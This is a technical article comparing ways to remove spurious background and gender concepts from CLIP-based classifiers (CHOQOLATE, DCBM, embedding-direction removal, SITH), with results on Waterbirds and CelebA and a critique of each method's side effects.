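The Shapley value of "lake" was 0.45, but removing the concept deleted 0.6 of the node's weight, because every pair containing it was removed entirely. "Webbed feet" lost two of its pairs, and its Shapley value fell from 2.7 to 1.7 times that of "long neck". Kazmierczak and colleagues describe the relative contributions within a node as unchanged, which is true of the remaining weights but not of the concepts' Shapley values.

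Rescaling can also have a large effect on a node made up almost entirely of unwanted concepts. If "lake", "sea" and "river" account for 99 per cent of its weight, deleting them and rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 100. A concept that had almost no weight before could then determine the node's value. Because CHOQOLATE groups correlated concepts, background concepts may well end up in the same node.

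### Waterbirds and CelebA results

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested removal on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious factor was gender. They compared it with a model trained without the spurious concepts from the start, and with four existing methods. Two of these, Group DRO and DFR, need group labels; DFR uses them to retrain the last layer on balanced groups. The other two, Ortho-Proj and Ortho-Cali, remove directions defined by text from CLIP's embedding space.

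| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOQOLATE, no removal | 84.6% | 46.5 ± 2.9% | 89.2% | 23.9 ± 2.7% |
| Trained without spurious concepts | 88.4% | 60.3 ± 3.5% | 91.8% | 32.2 ± 1.5% |
| CHOQOLATE, removal after training | 89.5% | 68.3 ± 10.1% | 92.4% | 37.8 ± 12.0% |
| Ortho-Proj | 88.5% | 58.8 ± 3.7% | 91.7% | 32.0 ± 3.3% |
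| Ortho-Cali | 88.6% | 64.1 ± 2.1% | 89.4% | 11.4 ± 4.2% |
| DFR | 85.7% | 53.2 ± 8.8% | 87.0% | 37.9 ± 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.1% | 67.3 ± 9.5% | 85.5% | 47.2 ± 3.2% |

Removal improved both measures on both datasets, and on Waterbirds it matched Group DRO without using group labels. On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 9.4 points higher, and CHOQOLATE still misclassified most of the worst group after removal.

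The results after removal also vary widely. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the worst group, but the unedited model was tested on the same groups and its results varied much less. The rescaling may be another cause, since it can enlarge small weights that differ from run to run.

Removing the concepts after training did at least as well as leaving them out from the start. The paper suggests that the longer concept list may improve training, and that deleting weights may suppress the unwanted pattern. Another possible reason is that a model trained without "lake" can only get background information from other scores, such as "webbed feet". A model trained with "lake" can get that information from the "lake" score instead, so deleting the concept can remove much of it.

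The researchers decided which concepts were spurious from the datasets' definitions. For Waterbirds, they marked nine of 57 concepts: green, sea, river, lake, grass, rocks, trees, sky and blue, although "green" and "blue" can also describe a bird. For CelebA, they marked 12 of 47, including "lipstick" and "beard", but kept "bushy eyebrows", "receding hairline" and "long hair", which may still indicate gender. The method therefore needs no label for each image, but someone must know what the bias is and recognise every concept that carries it.

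### Eight nodes for 200 bird species

CHOQOLATE was the most accurate of five methods on buildings and COCO scenes, with each method limited to eight intermediate values. On CUB's 200 species, it reached 34.20 per cent, compared with 35.84 per cent for the best alternative. Eight values are probably too few to distinguish so many species. A separate experiment varied the number of species, and accuracy fell from 88.47 per cent with 20 species to 54.56 per cent with all 200. The paper describes the settings as standard in both experiments and doesn't explain why their results for all 200 species differ.

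Long concept lists are also difficult to handle because a node for *M* concepts has *M*² weights. That is 3,249 weights for the 57 Waterbirds concepts, but about 20 million for the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model.

### Grouped scores can still be false

Grouping concepts doesn't correct a high score for an absent concept, because a node's only inputs are CLIP's scores. If an image that shows only a cat's face scores 0.9 for "whiskers" and 0.8 for "tail", the minimum is 0.8 and the maximum is 0.9, just as they would be for a whole cat. Taking the minimum can suppress a false score when the other score is low, but the scores for correlated concepts like these rise together.

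The same applies to backgrounds. In the linear example, "webbed feet" scored 0.6 for the landbird on water and 0.4 for the waterbird on land. If these scores replace the ones in the node example, the node's value after removing "lake" is 0.50 for the landbird and 0.45 for the waterbird, so the landbird again scores higher.

Node coherence, one of the paper's measures of quality, can increase with hallucination. It is the average correlation between the scores of a node's concepts, weighted by their Shapley values. If the "tail" score rises with the "whiskers" score whether or not the tail is visible, the two scores correlate more strongly than they would if the "tail" score fell when the tail was out of frame.

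CHOQOLATE does offer a more cautious explanation. One of its nodes for cats, dogs and cars combined ear, muzzle and torso. A user who sees these words together can take the node as a sign of an animal rather than as three separate detections. Kazmierczak and colleagues similarly claim that the groups show the entanglement, which a single score would hide. But because all the weights are positive, the explanation can never show the absence of a concept, such as a missing tail, as evidence against "cat".

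### Deleting image regions that match a word

*DCBM* (Prasse et al., 2025) uses pieces of images as concepts, so unwanted concepts are removed from the concept list. Segmentation or detection models cut regions out of the training images, typically using 50 images per class. CLIP's image encoder embeds the regions, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 2,048 groups by default. The centre of each group becomes a concept.

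To remove "stone", a user enters the word, and DCBM deletes every concept whose cosine similarity to the word's text embedding exceeds a threshold. The classifier then trains on the remaining concepts. The user has to know what to remove and choose the threshold. Some pictures of stones stay if it is too high, and useful concepts are also deleted if it is too low. The regions are rectangular crops, so a picture of a seabird on a rock may match "stone", and deleting it would also remove information about the bird.

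DCBM computes concept scores by comparing images with images, which avoids CLIP's unreliable comparison between images and text. The removal step reintroduces that comparison because it relies on the similarity between a picture and a word. The long list of concepts also makes it easy for a classifier trained after the deletion to detect stones again by combining the remaining scores. CLIP's embeddings have at most 1,024 entries in the three versions that Prasse and colleagues used, so at least half of the 2,048 scores are redundant.

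### Removing components of the embedding

Removing a direction from the image embedding affects every score that CLIP computes from it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find directions in a large set of image embeddings by singular value decomposition, which identifies the main ways in which the embeddings vary. They keep 50 directions and rotate them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. An embedding then becomes approximately

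$$v\approx\sum_{j=1}^{50}\alpha_j C_j$$

where the directions $C_j$ are at right angles to one another. To remove a direction, they set its $\alpha_j$ to zero and rebuild the embedding from the rest.

For Waterbirds, the unwanted directions were identified using descriptions that combined different birds and backgrounds. A direction counted as spurious if its best-matching descriptions named various species but the same background. This method requires knowing which backgrounds matter, but it doesn't require background labels for the images.

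They then classified the images by comparing the new embeddings with those of "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent, and average accuracy from 84.8 to 89.6 per cent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave only 39.0 per cent on the worst group, so almost all of the gain came from removing the backgrounds.

Results on other datasets show how much information rebuilding the embedding can lose. On iWildCam, which contains camera-trap photographs of 182 classes of animal, rebuilding lowered accuracy from 6.2 to 3.8 per cent, although removing location-related directions then raised it to 18.8 per cent. On CelebA, where the unwanted attribute was eyeglasses, not gender, rebuilding lowered average accuracy from 81.2 to 78.1 per cent. Removal then raised the average to 82.6 per cent. Worst-group accuracy after removal was 75.1 per cent,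 less than a point above the original 74.2.

A direction can also contain both wanted and unwanted information. If one direction represents both seabirds and the sea, removing it discards information about both. Some information about the sea will remain if other directions that looked harmless also contain it.

### Editing CLIP's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, make the change in CLIP itself, with a method called SITH. Each attention head has a matrix that determines what information it passes on. SITH splits this matrix into separate parts:

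$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $u_i$ is a direction that the head reads from its input, $v_i$ is the direction it writes to its output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero removes that connection and leaves the rest of the head intact. Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of an open-source CLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 connections each, for a total of 4,096 across the four layers.

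To describe a connection, SITH writes $v_i$ as a sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet. It chooses phrases that match the direction and are also similar in meaning to those already chosen. The phrases for one connection included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". A language model then uses these descriptions to identify which connections relate to the background. The procedure uses no images, but someone has to describe the task to the language model.

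On Waterbirds, suppressing the background connections raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent and overall accuracy from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent. Removing the same number of connections at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1 per cent, so the choice of connections matters. Switching off whole heads, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done, raised worst-group accuracy to 68.0 per cent. Suppressing individual connections was only slightly better on this test, though it may preserve more of what the heads do for other tasks.

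Favoring phrases with similar meanings makes SITH's descriptions easier to read, but they can omit part of what a connection does. If a connection writes information about both beaches and gulls, SITH's description may mention only beaches. Removing that connection would also affect the recognition of gulls.

An edit to CLIP's weights affects every later use of the model, including tasks that require it to recognize a beach. Gentile and colleagues measured the side effects of a different edit, which suppressed nudity and violence in image search. After the edit, the correct safe result appeared among the first ten for 74.5 per cent of safe text queries, down from 75.1, and for 77.3 per cent of safe image queries, up from 77.0. The benefit was also small, at 0.2 points for unsafe text queries and 1.5 for unsafe image queries. These figures don't show how much the background edit would harm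 performance on a task that depends on scenery.

### Comparing the removal methods

The three methods with before-and-after results on Waterbirds gained almost the same amount on the worst group.

| Method | CLIP model | Classifier | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOQOLATE | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | trained on Waterbirds | 46.5% | 68.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | similarity to class names | 38.1% | 60.7% |
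| SITH | ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP | similarity to class names | 47.9% | 70.6% |

The similar gains don't show that the methods are equally good, because they were measured with different CLIP models and classifiers. The methods also require different inputs from the user, and their edits can destroy different information.

| Method | What someone must supply | What changes | Useful information at risk |
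|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | names of unwanted concepts | weights in the linear classifier | any valid evidence from those concepts |
| CHOQOLATE | names of unwanted concepts | their own weights and all their pair weights | pairs shared with wanted concepts |
| DCBM | a word and a similarity threshold | the list of image-based concepts | regions that show both the object and its surroundings |
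| Zhao and colleagues | images, and descriptions of wanted and unwanted features | the image embedding | anything outside the 50 directions or mixed into the removed ones |
| SITH | a description of the task for a language model | CLIP's attention heads | anything else the removed connections carry, in every later task |

Changing the embedding or CLIP's weights could lower a concept score that is inflated by the background, which deleting concept names can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text embedding of "webbed feet" is 0.8 along a bird direction and 0.6 along a water direction. A waterbird on land, with bird and water coordinates (1, 0), scores 0.8 for "webbed feet". A landbird on a lake, at (0.4, 1), scores 0.92. Deleting "lake" from the concept list changes neither score. Setting the water coordinate to zero lowers the landbird's score to 0.32 and leaves the waterbird's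 at 0.8.

Zhao et al. and Gentile et al. tested their edits with class names rather than concept bottleneck scores. A natural next step would be to repeat Kim et al.'s background test with bird-attribute scores computed from the edited embeddings.

No edit like this works for a cat's tail. Removing the direction for "tail" would damage both the correct scores for whole cats and the false scores for close-ups. Removing a direction for "cat" would lower the false scores, but it would also remove much of what the classifier needs to recognise the animal.
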